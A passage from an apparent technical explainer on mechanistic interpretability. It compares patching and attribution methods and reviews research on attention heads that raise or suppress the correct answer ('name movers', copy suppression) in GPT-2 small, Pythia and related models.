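The methods give the same numbers if we also hold the MLPs and the normalisation scale fixed. Let h be the head's output on the original prompt and h′ its output on the new one. Let d be the adjusted answer direction from the previous section, with the gain, the centring and the original scale σ already included. The readout on the original prompt is then

readout = d · r + constant

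where r is the final stream. If everything except the head stays fixed, patching changes the stream from r to r − h + h′. The constant doesn't change, so

readout before − readout after = d · r − d · (r − h + h′) = d · h − d · h′

The terms d · h and d · h′ are the attribution scores of the head's two outputs, so patching lowers the readout by exactly the difference between them.

Both scores must use the direction and scale from the original prompt. The score of h′ may therefore differ from the head's attribution score on the new prompt, which has its own scale and possibly a different correct answer. For example, neither "Mary" nor "John" is correct after "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", but we still project the head's output onto "Mary" minus "John".

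Direct logit attribution is the special case where h′ is zero, because the second score is then also zero. Setting h′ to the head's average output over a set of prompts gives the version of attribution that subtracts the average.

If we let the scale change from σ to σ′ but keep the MLPs fixed, a correction appears. Write s and s′ for the two scores and R for the contribution of everything else, leaving aside the constant bias terms. The readout then falls by

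(s − s′) − (R + s′) × (σ/σ′ − 1)

With s′ = 0, this is the previous section's formula for removing a head. The full algorithm recomputes the scale and the MLP outputs, so its result is the difference in scores plus the effect of the changes in both.

### The example with two heads

In the previous section's example, the answer direction is (2, −1, 0), the scale is 2, and head A writes (1, 0, 1). Suppose that on a corrupted prompt A writes (0, 0, 1), while head B writes (−0.5, 0.5, 0) on both prompts. With the scale and MLPs fixed, we get:

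| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of its output on the clean prompt | +1.0 | −0.75 |
| Score of its output on the corrupted prompt | 0 | −0.75 |
| Support for "Mary" measured by patching | +1.0 | 0 |

Attribution measures what a head contributes on one prompt, while patching measures how much that contribution changes between two prompts. By attribution, head B opposes the answer, lowering the readout by 0.75 on the clean prompt. Patching B has no effect because its output is the same vector on both prompts.

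An effect of zero doesn't show that B is irrelevant. B may favour "John" in every sentence, in which case it has little to do with the task. But if the corrupted prompt keeps both names and changes only who gives the drink, B may be responding to a name that appears in both prompts. On a third prompt without these names, B might write (0, 0, 0), and patching in that output would give B an effect of −0.75.

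The patched effects of all components, including the MLPs and the starting vector, also have a fixed sum. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that replacing the whole final state at the last position has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. Because the final state is the sum of all the components' outputs, their separate effects add up to the effect of replacing that state when the scale is fixed. If this replacement lowers the readout by 4 nats and one head alone lowers it by 5, the other components must together raise it by 1.

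Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a similar rule for perpendicular parts of a state. To a first approximation, a part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest moves the output the opposite way. They developed the rule to examine methods that train a direction so that copying the state along it changes the answer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying a single learned direction changed the model's judgement of a film review three times as much as replacing the whole prompt. They conclude that an effect above 100% isn't stronger evidence that a part carries the concept. The same caution applies to a head whose effect exceeds the whole difference between two prompts, because the excess depends on other components opposing it.

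### Two directions, opposite signs

Kevin Wang et al. copied corrupted outputs into the clean run, so a drop in the logit difference meant that a head had supported the correct name. Han-yu Wang started from the corrupted readout and measured how far intervening on a head's direct path moved it towards the clean result, so a rise meant support. Han-yu Wang also divided this change by the full gap between the two readouts. A reader who compares the two papers' numbers without reversing the sign of one set would mistake writers for cancellers.

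| Direction of copying | Change recorded | Supporting head | Opposing head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted into clean | patched − clean | negative | positive |
| Clean into corrupted | patched − corrupted | positive | negative |

The order of the two answers in the readout must also stay the same in every run. Even if the corrupted prompt makes "John" the correct answer, the readout is still the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit. Changing the order to put each prompt's correct answer first would reverse the readout's sign between the runs being compared.

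If everything but the head stays fixed, restoring the head and corrupting it have effects of equal size and opposite sign. Recomputing the MLPs can make the sizes differ, just as the responses of later layers do for total effects. For example, if a signal from either of two heads is enough to trigger an MLP, restoring one head brings back the MLP's contribution, but corrupting one head doesn't remove it.

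Recent patching studies still use both conventions. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) copies clean activations into the corrupted run and interprets a rise in the logit difference as a sign that the activation holds critical information. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) compares an intervention with the original run and calls a component "necessary" if a reading of the idiom becomes less probable. "Necessary" is a strong word for any drop, since a small one shows only that the component contributed something. The paper interprets a rise to mean that the component isn't required for that reading or may even inhibit it. Anyone looking for cancellers has to separate these two possibilities, because a component that merely isn't required doesn't oppose the reading.

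### What differs between the prompts

Since a head that writes the same vector on both prompts has no effect, the corrupted prompt determines which heads patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the Mary and John sentence, and Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, suggests another that changes only the order of the names. Applied to the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they give the following:

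| Names in the corrupted sentence | What changes in the answer |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The correct name and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | The correct name, but not its position |
| John and Mary … John | The position of the correct name, but not the name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and the fact that one appears twice |

Kevin Wang et al. separated the effects of name and position in four GPT-2 small heads that steer later heads away from the repeated name. They patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that changed either the repeated name or the position of its first occurrence, then recomputed the later layers. With a random name in the original position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the original name but the position reversed, it fell to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit. Name and position both affected the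 answer, but position mattered more. A single corrupted prompt that changed both would have revealed the heads without separating the two effects.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that whether a head appears to have an effect can depend on how the prompt is changed. They prompted GPT-2 small with text of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number up to 100. The model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. When they added random noise to the prompt's number and used the resulting activations for head 5.6 (layer 5, head 6, counting from zero), this fell to 82.5%. When they instead patched in the head's output for a different number, it was 88.0%. The head probably encodes the presence of a number but not its value, so the noise damaged that information while a different number preserved it.

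The noise experiment can be useful for finding heads that help the model continue with a number, and the patching experiment for finding heads that depend on the particular number. But noise can also push the model into states that ordinary text never produces, which may make even the sign of a head's effect unreliable.

Zhang and Nanda found a case where adding noise probably made a helpful head look harmful. They used activation patching on the Mary and John task, copying each head's clean output into a corrupted run and flagging heads whose effects were more than two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the run by adding noise to the second "John", two of their three metrics flagged head 0.10 as harmful to the answer. Kevin Wang et al. had evidence that this head helps by detecting the repeated name, and it didn't appear as harmful when the corrupted prompt had "Mary"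 in place of the second "John".

Noise also disrupted the attention of the heads that copy the correct name into the answer. On clean prompts, these heads put an average weight of 0.58 on the correct name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" swapped the two names' roles but otherwise preserved this pattern, whereas noise split the heads' attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing a word with a similar one wherever possible, though they say their evidence that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms is tentative.

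Even when the replacements are ordinary words, the result depends on which words are changed. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", they detected just one of the three main name-copying heads under most settings. When they corrupted the first two names, they found all three in nearly every version of the experiment. They were measuring total effects rather than direct ones, but path patching is also sensitive to this choice because the corrupted prompt supplies the vector that replaces the head's output.

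In more recent work on learning from examples within a prompt, researchers choose prompt pairs to target heads with a particular role. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied patterns of arbitrary words in which the third word repeats either the first or the second. Wessel found heads that process the rule by patching with prompt pairs that change the rule but keep the answer word, and heads that retrieve the answer word by patching with pairs that change that word but keep the rule. Han-yu Wang similarly keeps the final pair of digits fixed and changes the rule behind the labelled examples, so heads that respond only to the final digits should have effects near zero.

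A narrow contrast makes each finding easier to interpret but misses heads that contribute equally on both prompts. With one example in the prompt, Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time on one of the rules. Copying in the detected heads' outputs from ten-example prompts raised this to 88%, compared with 99% when the model's own prompt had ten examples. Wessel suspects the remaining gap comes from early heads that support both rules, which the comparison missed.

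### Metrics that hide cancellers

Some metrics, such as probability, can miss a head that lowers the correct answer's score because they have too little room to fall. Zhang and Nanda demonstrated this with heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small, which both lower the correct name's score. After they changed the second "John" to "Mary", the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring either head's clean output could lower that probability by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected only if the probability fell by at least about 0.027. Restoring head 11.10's output lowered it by 0.022, so they missed that head. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

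With three unrelated names, the original answer's probability was about 0.0005 before patching. The probability metric missed both heads, but the logit difference again revealed them. The problem is less severe when copying in the opposite direction, because the correct name's probability on clean prompts usually has room to rise when a canceller's contribution disappears.

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* instead adds up the probabilities of continuations that fit an idiom's figurative meaning, does the same for the literal meaning, and measures the change in each total. Researchers can then check whether a component raises one total, lowers the other, or does both. But each total must lie between zero and one, so a component that opposes an already improbable reading will appear to have little effect.

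KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, has another drawback because it finds heads that matter without showing whether they raise or lower the answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used it in the number experiment to compare the patched model's predictions with the original ones. Patching either a writer or a canceller moves the predictions away from the original, so both give positive values.

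Heimersheim and Nanda explain why a signed metric causes problems in a different task, judging whether a list of components explains a behaviour. A list with half of the supporting heads and none of the opposing heads can match or exceed the model's full logit difference. KL divergence penalises both kinds of error, but it also tracks changes unrelated to the question. The logit difference is better for assigning signs to heads.

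### The cost, and a faster estimate

Measuring the direct effect of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 146 runs for each pair of prompts, two to save the outputs and one for each head. For 200 pairs, that is 29,200 runs, which is manageable for a small model. The separate run for each head lets the MLPs and the normalisation scale respond to the patch. If we hold those fixed as well, we need only the two saved runs, because each effect is then the difference between two attribution scores.

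Tracing routes between heads takes much more computation. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. The later head in each pair has three inputs to test (query, key and value), which makes 28,512 final runs per pair of prompts, even without separating token positions. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that patching every neuron at every position of a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla would take 2.7 billion interventions.

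Attribution patching, the gradient method from the previous section, avoids these runs. With h and h′ again standing for the head's outputs on the original and new prompts, the estimated change in the readout is

(h′ − h) · g

where g is the gradient of the readout with respect to the head's output. Each entry of g is the rate at which the readout would change if we nudged the corresponding entry of the output. Two ordinary runs provide h and h′, and one backward pass provides the gradients for every component at once. Nanda, who introduced the technique for language models, estimated that it would be about 30,000 times as fast as patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

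The plain gradient estimates a total effect. To estimate a direct effect, we can block the gradient at the other heads. If we also block it at the MLPs and hold the scale fixed, the gradient g equals the adjusted answer direction d. The estimate is then d · h′ − d · h, which is exactly the difference in attribution scores. The estimate is approximate only when the response being estimated is non-linear.

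Attention weights give the clearest example of where the gradient estimate fails. Suppose a later head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", and its weight on "Mary" is 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the difference between the two match scores. On the clean prompt x is 6 and the weight is about 0.998, while on the corrupted prompt x is 0 and the weight is 0.5. If each unit of weight on "Mary" adds 2 nats to the readout, patching the query lowers the readout by about 1 nat. The gradient at x = 6 predicts a fall of about 0.03 nats, because the curve is nearly flat there.

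Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in Pythia-12B, especially among queries and keys. They correct for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and using the gradient only for what happens afterwards. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two additional ordinary runs. The failure affects estimates of an early head's total effect and of routes into a later head's query or key, but not estimates of a head's direct effect on the answer, since path patching keeps all the other heads fixed.

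Their other correction deals with heads whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +2 nats and the indirect effect is −1.9, for a total of +0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total shrinks to 0.005 and the head seems irrelevant. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that offsets the head exposes the head's direct effect. This method takes one backward pass per layer, and taking absolute values removes the signs of the effects.

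*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes a variant called edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between components instead of the components themselves. A later version uses integrated gradients, which combine gradients from several points between the two prompts, so a flat gradient at one point affects the estimate less.

Nanda found that the basic estimate works fairly well for small pieces such as head outputs but poorly for the whole residual stream, and recommends it for finding candidates. Kramár and colleagues likewise use their estimates only to decide which components to patch first. A search for writers and cancellers can rank the heads by the size of the estimate, then run path patching on the top-ranked heads to measure the sign of their direct effects.

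## Which heads were first found to lower the right answer?

Kevin Wang et al. used path patching on the Mary and John task and found three heads in GPT-2 small that clearly raise the correct name's logit relative to the other name's (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and two that clearly lower it (10.7 and 11.10). Head 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10, and appears as L10H7 in other papers.

Their 15 templates all describe two people, one of whom gives or says something to the other. A typical one is "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. They used each template with the first two names in both orders, so a head couldn't produce the right answer by always copying the first name or always copying the second.

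With the three-name sentences as the corrupted prompts, patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference well below its average of 3.56, while patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it well above. Kevin Wang et al. called the heads that support the right answer "name movers" and the heads that oppose it "negative name movers". On this task and readout, the name movers are writers and the negative name movers are cancellers.

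### From a sign to a function

Measuring how much a head raises or lowers the right answer doesn't show how the head does it. Kevin Wang et al. proposed that name movers attend to a name and copy it into the prediction, and they checked this in three ways.

From the last position, the name mover heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. Earlier heads, called S-Inhibition heads, contribute to this by reducing the name movers' attention to the repeated name.

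They then plotted a head's attention to a name against the dot product of its output with that name's unembedding vector, for both the correct name and the repeated name. The correlation was above 0.81 over 500 samples, so the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit. This dot product is direct logit attribution for a single token without the final normalisation. Kevin Wang et al. report that approximating the normalisation gave similar results.

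The third check was the copy score, which measures what a head would write if it attended to only one name. The researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, which combines the value and output projections. They applied the final normalisation and the unembedding, then checked whether the original name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. For each of the three name movers, it was among them in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

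The negative name movers have attention patterns similar to those of the name movers but write in the opposite direction. To score them, Kevin Wang et al. reversed the sign of the OV matrix, so that a name appears in the top five if the head would strongly lower its logit. This negative copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 therefore lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, which here is "Mary".

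The copy score shows what a head does with a name it attends to, but not when it would attend to a name in other text. Kevin Wang et al. also ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once, where the model can predict each token in the second half by copying from the first. Most name movers raised the logit of the correct next token and the negative name movers lowered it, so neither group acts only on names. Olsson and colleagues' 2022 work on induction heads had already described heads that lower the correct token's logit on such sequences.

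Kevin Wang et al. also tested what the two negative heads contribute to their proposed circuit, a set of 26 heads that they considered responsible for the task. They replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. The circuit alone gave a logit difference of about 3.10, and they then removed the negative heads from it:

| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3.10 |
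| 10.7 | 3.27 |
| 11.10 | 3.13 |
| Both | 4.07 |

Removing either head alone made little difference, but removing both raised the result by almost 1. This suggests that their work overlaps, so one can make up for the loss of the other.

A simpler circuit that left out the negative heads and the backup heads that take over when name movers are missing came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. The 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Researchers who judged circuits only by how closely they matched the model's logit difference would have had no reason to include the two negative heads.

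### How copy suppression works

Kevin Wang et al. showed that the negative heads lower the names they attend to, but didn't establish why they attend to them or what they do in ordinary text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, answered both questions for head 10.7. They found that its main function has three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
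2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head's output lowers that token's logit.

After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word "war" more likely. In the Mary and John sentence, the name movers in layer 9 raise the logit of "Mary", and 10.7 lowers it in the same way. Here "Mary" is the right answer, so 10.7 makes the right answer less likely, though not by enough to change which name the model predicts.

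McDougall and colleagues tested whether the name movers cause the negative heads to attend to the correct name. They replaced the name movers' contribution to the negative heads' input with its value from the three-name sentences. The difference between the negative heads' attention to the correct name and to the first occurrence of the other name then shrank to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. The negative heads' preference for the correct name thus depends on the name movers' earlier output.

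This probably also explains the results of removing the negative heads. When 10.7 lowers a predicted token, 11.10 detects a weaker prediction and suppresses it less, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress it more.

### Testing the steps in the model's weights

Copy suppression makes a prediction about each of the head's two matrices, which McDougall and colleagues checked for every token in the vocabulary. Let uᵢ be the unembedding vector of token i, and let eⱼ be the vector that represents token j after the first MLP. The first matrix determines what the head writes:

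change in the logit of i when the head attends to j = uᵢ · W_OV eⱼ

If the head suppresses the tokens it attends to, this number should be very negative when i and j are the same token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

The second matrix determines where the head attends:

attention score for j when the model is predicting i = uᵢ · W_QK eⱼ

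Here the query at the current position comes from the unembedding vector of the predicted token. For copy suppression, the same token in the earlier text must get the highest score, and it did for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the second result could just mean that the head attends to earlier copies of the current token, whatever the model predicts next. As a control, McDougall and colleagues replaced the query's unembedding vector with the vector that represents the token as an input. The match became much weaker, which suggests that the head responds to predictions rather than to repeated input.

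These calculations assume an ideal case in which each position holds information about only one token. To test the output result on real text, McDougall and colleagues took cases from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in which the head put more than 10% of its attention on an earlier token. In 78.24% of these cases, that token was among the ten the head suppressed most. When it was in the top ten but not first, the most suppressed token was usually a variant of it, such as "prison" for "prisons". The head thus seems to suppress variants of a word as well as the word itself.

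The ideal case describes attention less accurately. When McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of the query along the predicted token's unembedding vector, the head's attention to that token often fell considerably. On the Mary and John task, the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to the "Mary" vector mattered slightly more for 10.7's attention than the part along it. The researchers don't know what this perpendicular part represents.

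### How much of head 10.7 does this explain?

McDougall and colleagues next measured how much of the head's effect on ordinary text would remain if the head did nothing but copy suppression. They split its output by source token, as in direct logit attribution, and changed it in two ways:

- They kept the contributions of only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages.
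- From each remaining contribution, they kept only the part that lowers the source token's own logit.

They then used KL divergence to measure how far this changed the model's predictions, and compared the result with replacing the head's entire direct contribution with its average:

effect explained = 1 − (KL after keeping only copy suppression) / (KL after averaging the direct effect)

Together, the two restrictions preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. The first alone preserved 95.2% and the second alone 81.1%, so most of the loss comes from limiting what the head can write. On the 1% of predictions that changed most when the head's output was replaced with its average, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect.

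The figure covers only the head's direct effect, which is most of its effect on the loss. Averaging its direct path raised the model's loss by about 0.010, while averaging all its indirect paths raised it by about 0.002. The loss was about 3.03, so the head has only a small effect on the model's predictions overall.

The result also depends on the metric. When McDougall and colleagues measured the average change in loss, copy suppression accounted for 82% of the effect. When they averaged the sizes of the changes, ignoring whether each one helped or hurt, it accounted for only 45%. They attribute the lower figure to the many cases where the head isn't very useful. Head 10.7 scored highest on the KL measure, but many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50%, so its 76.9% is less distinctive than it would be if ordinary heads scored near zero.

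A more important limitation is that the test keeps the head's real attention weights, so it doesn't test whether copy suppression explains how the head computes them. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated attention using only the predicted tokens' unembedding vectors, and changed nothing else about the head's output, they recovered just 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting two numbers for each token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. In most of the worst remaining failures, the head had attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues think their calculation missed some copy suppression of such words, not that the head was doing something else. The evidence that copy suppression explains the head's output is therefore stronger than the evidence that it explains the head's attention.

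### Do larger models have such heads?

McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several model families by how much they lower the correct name on the Mary and John task and, separately, by how much they lower the correct token in repeated random text. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated. This suggests that the same process causes both effects, and that neither effect is specific to names or random tokens.

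McDougall and colleagues found such heads in models as large as Pythia-6.9B. They also found copy suppression on web text in Llama-2 7B and 13B, but the individual heads had weaker effects. On the Mary and John task, Llama-2's heads did not divide clearly into supporting and opposing ones. McDougall and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the behaviour over more heads and may solve this task differently. These results don't show how the cancellers that Han-yu Wang found on other tasks work.

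Researchers have also used these labels for other models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists head 9.1 in Pythia-160M as a negative name mover, following earlier work on that model. It describes the head as having the same attention pattern as the name movers but lowering the names it attends to. Yet it also describes such heads as improving performance by lowering the wrong name. Name movers attend mainly to the correct name, so a head with the same pattern and the opposite output would mostly lower the correct name, as in GPT-2 small.

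A head that lowers the logit of the name it attends to can still help if that name is the wrong answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes three such heads, one each in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They attend from the last position to the second occurrence of the repeated name, with average weights of 0.934, 0.336 and 0.527, and lower that name's logit. In the sentence about Mary and John, they would lower the logit of "John". These heads would count as writers if their direct effects are large enough, even though they suppress a name as head 10.7 does.

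### Is the model hedging?

Kevin Wang et al. speculated that negative name movers help the model "hedge". Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the correct token, so a confident mistake is very costly. Suppose a model has to choose between copying a word and another option, and copying is correct 90% of the time. The average penalties for two levels of confidence are:

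99% on copying: −0.9 × ln(0.99) − 0.1 × ln(0.01) ≈ 0.47

90% on copying: −0.9 × ln(0.90) − 0.1 × ln(0.10) ≈ 0.33

If a model is 99% confident in predictions that are right nine times in ten, a head that lowers its confidence to 90% makes the correct predictions worse but still reduces the average penalty. A researcher who tested the head only on sentences where copying is correct would see only the harm. The Mary and John sentences are all of this kind, because the answer is always a name from earlier in the text.

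McDougall and colleagues found some support for this. Most heads make GPT-2 small's predictions more concentrated on a few tokens, but head 10.7 spreads them out. They also compared the probabilities the model assigned with how often its predictions were correct, and found that 10.7 reduces overconfidence while most heads increase it. They write that removing the head's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident, but removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more confident. They probably reversed the two words.

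The head also harms almost as many web-text predictions as it helps, though it reduces the loss on average. This is compatible with hedging, but it doesn't distinguish negative heads from others, because McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions.

They warn that better calibration may be a side effect rather than the reason these heads form. They consider two other explanations. In the first, early heads learn to copy words because a word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again. This copying is often indiscriminate, as in "All's fair in love and love", and later heads learn to correct it. In the second, GPT-2 small tends to repeat the current token because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and negative heads counteract this. The second can't be the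 whole explanation, because models with separate matrices also have negative heads.

The least suppressed tokens are mostly function words, such as "of" and "the". This fits the copying explanation, because seeing "of" once hardly changes how likely it is to appear later. McDougall and colleagues point out that it also fits the other two. Function words tend to have shorter unembedding vectors, so the model may be less prone to predict them overconfidently or to repeat them immediately.

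If the head exists to hedge against overconfidence, it should help most when the model gives a wrong token an extremely high probability, especially early in the head's development. If it exists to correct indiscriminate copying, it should develop alongside copying or soon afterwards. *Copying Before Suppression* reports the second pattern in its three models, where components already wrote the repeated name when performance was lowest and suppression developed later. This somewhat favours the copying explanation, but the paper chose its suppressing heads because they help with the correct name. It also didn't track head 10.7, and a head that limits overconfidence could develop after copying too.

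### When the text contradicts a fact

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, also identified heads 10.7 and 11.10, in a task where lowering a copied word helps the model give a true answer. They gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model can complete by copying "Google" from the text or recalling "Apple" from training. It favored the copied answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

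Ortu and colleagues scored each head by projecting its output onto the logit of the false answer minus that of the true one. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 33% and 37% of all the negative contributions, which work against copying the false answer. Both heads attend to the false answer and lower its logit, rather than raising the logit of the true one. Removing both reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

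These heads suppress a copied word in both cases, but they are cancellers when "Mary" is correct and writers when "Apple" is. If we instead count following the redefinition as correct, the right answer is "Google" and the heads are cancellers again.

Ortu and colleagues then strengthened the effect by multiplying each head's attention from the last position to the false answer by five, without reducing the other weights to compensate. The share of true answers rose to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from about 30% to 50%.

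### General or selective suppression?

These results leave open whether the heads suppress false statements in particular or copied words in general, because every prompt contained a false statement. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced most of the original results and then tested this question. On the original GPT-2 small prompts, they obtained the following:

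| Attention to the false answer multiplied by | True answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

A multiplier of 10 worked best, rather than the 5 that Ortu and colleagues had reported, but the difference is small. At 100, the model mostly gave neither answer. Multipliers of up to 10 on randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect, so the improvement depends on these particular heads.

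To separate the two explanations, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statement with the true one, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should do little here if they suppress only falsehoods, but true answers became steadily less common as the multiplier increased. In GPT-2 small, they fell below 90% with a multiplier of 5. With a multiplier of 10, they fell below 70% in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-6.9B, the words that replaced the true answers were mostly "the" or "also".

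This is good evidence for general copy suppression, and it agrees with what McDougall and colleagues found in the weights of head 10.7. But it contradicts the original study less than Campregher and colleagues suggest. They attribute the selective suppression view to Ortu and colleagues, who had cited the earlier work on copy suppression to explain the two heads.

The more serious problem is that strengthening these heads may not improve factual recall. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 small prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, as "Microsoft" is in "Microsoft Office". With a multiplier of 10, the model gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others, where it gave neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time. Suppressing the false answer therefore often let the model copy the true one from elsewhere in the prompt. The experiment strengthened attention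 only to the false answer's position, so the answer inside the subject's name didn't get the same extra suppression. In Pythia-6.9B the gap was much smaller, and strengthening the heads raised true answers from about 30% to 40% on prompts where the subject's name didn't contain the answer.

Another reproduction found a problem with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues said they kept only facts that each model could complete correctly without the false statement. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that GPT-2 small's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B's for 9,137. They rebuilt the datasets with the stated filter and still reproduced the main findings about attention heads in both models. Both reproductions came from the University of Amsterdam and share an author, so they aren't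 fully independent.

Campregher and colleagues found that strengthening the heads produced more true answers when the prompt's two sentences had different structures. With a multiplier of 5, the model gave 7,651 true answers across 10,000 prompts such as "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", compared with 5,032 when the two sentences were identical. They suggest that changing the structure weakens the model's tendency to copy. Dotsinski and colleagues also found a markedly lower logit for the false answer when they turned the second sentence into a question.

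The heads' effects also vary with the subject matter. In GPT-2 small, Campregher and colleagues found that the main heads' effects differed in strength, but not in direction, between types of answer, such as places and languages. In Pythia-6.9B, heads 18.10 and 24.5 supported the copied answer for some types and the true answer for others. Their effects averaged 0.00 and 0.03 over the whole dataset, so a search based on averages would miss them. Dotsinski and colleagues found that strengthening the suppressing heads in GPT-2 small didn't work for subjects that were rare in the original dataset, more than half of which concerned vehicles, computers and electronics. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found one head that strongly favoured the copied answer, while many heads contributed to support for the true answer.

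## How are heads sorted into writers and cancellers?

Han-yu Wang applied one procedure to several models and tasks and sorted every head with a large enough direct effect by the sign of that effect, whereas the research on heads 10.7 and 11.10 started from a few strong heads and examined what they do. In Wang's procedure, direct logit attribution first produces a shortlist of heads, and path patching then measures each shortlisted head's direct effect.

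### The prompts

Han-yu Wang used three models from the Pythia family, with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. The first and third have 384 attention heads each, and the second has 128. Each prompt has four labelled pairs of digits from 0 to 7 and a fifth pair for the model to label:

3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,

Here, a pair gets the label A if its digits add up to more than 7. Since 6 + 3 = 9, the answer is A.

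This rule belongs to Wang's "hierarchical" family. The other three rules in the family are that the first digit is greater than 3, the second digit is greater than 3, and the two digits are equal. The second family, "modular", tests whether the sum of the digits is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The prompts look the same in both families. Wang ran the whole procedure separately for each of the six combinations of three models and two families.

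Four examples don't always identify the rule. In the prompt above, they also fit the rule that the second digit is greater than 3, which would make the answer B. Because the digits are random, about 59% of prompts for the "equal digits" rule would have no equal pair among the four examples. The study counts the label that follows from the hidden rule as the correct answer. This ambiguity may partly explain why the models chose that label only 55% to 61% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

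For each setting, Han-yu Wang drew three separate sets of prompts: 192 prompts for attribution, 200 pairs for path patching, and 500 pairs for testing the finished groups. Picking the highest-scoring of hundreds of heads favors those that scored high partly by chance, and these will usually score lower on new prompts. Testing heads on the same prompts used to select them would therefore exaggerate their effect.

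### Stage one: a shortlist from attribution

Attribution takes little enough compute to score all 384 heads first. Path patching every head on 200 pairs of prompts would take 76,800 patched runs, compared with 4,400 for a shortlist of 22 heads.

The score is the direct logit attribution from the second section, with the head's average output subtracted. Han-yu Wang then permutes the labels of the examples, scores the head again, and subtracts this second score from the first. Permuting the labels breaks the link between the digits and their labels, so the second score can't depend on the rule that the examples demonstrate. If a head scores +0.30 with the true labels and averages +0.25 with permuted ones, its corrected score is +0.05.

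A corrected score may still differ from zero by chance. Wang therefore repeated the permutation with 20 random seeds to see how much each head's score varies when the labels carry no information about the rule. Comparing the head's observed score with these permuted scores gives a p-value, the probability of a score at least as extreme as the observed one if the true labels made no difference.

With 384 heads, the usual limit of 0.05 would let through about 19 heads by luck even if none responded to the labels. Han-yu Wang therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass, here to 10%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that grows with its rank:

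limit at rank k = 0.10 × k / (number of heads)

For 384 heads, the p-value limit is about 0.00026 at rank 1 and 0.0026 at rank 10. The procedure finds the last head in the ranking whose p-value is within its limit, and accepts that head and every head ranked above it.

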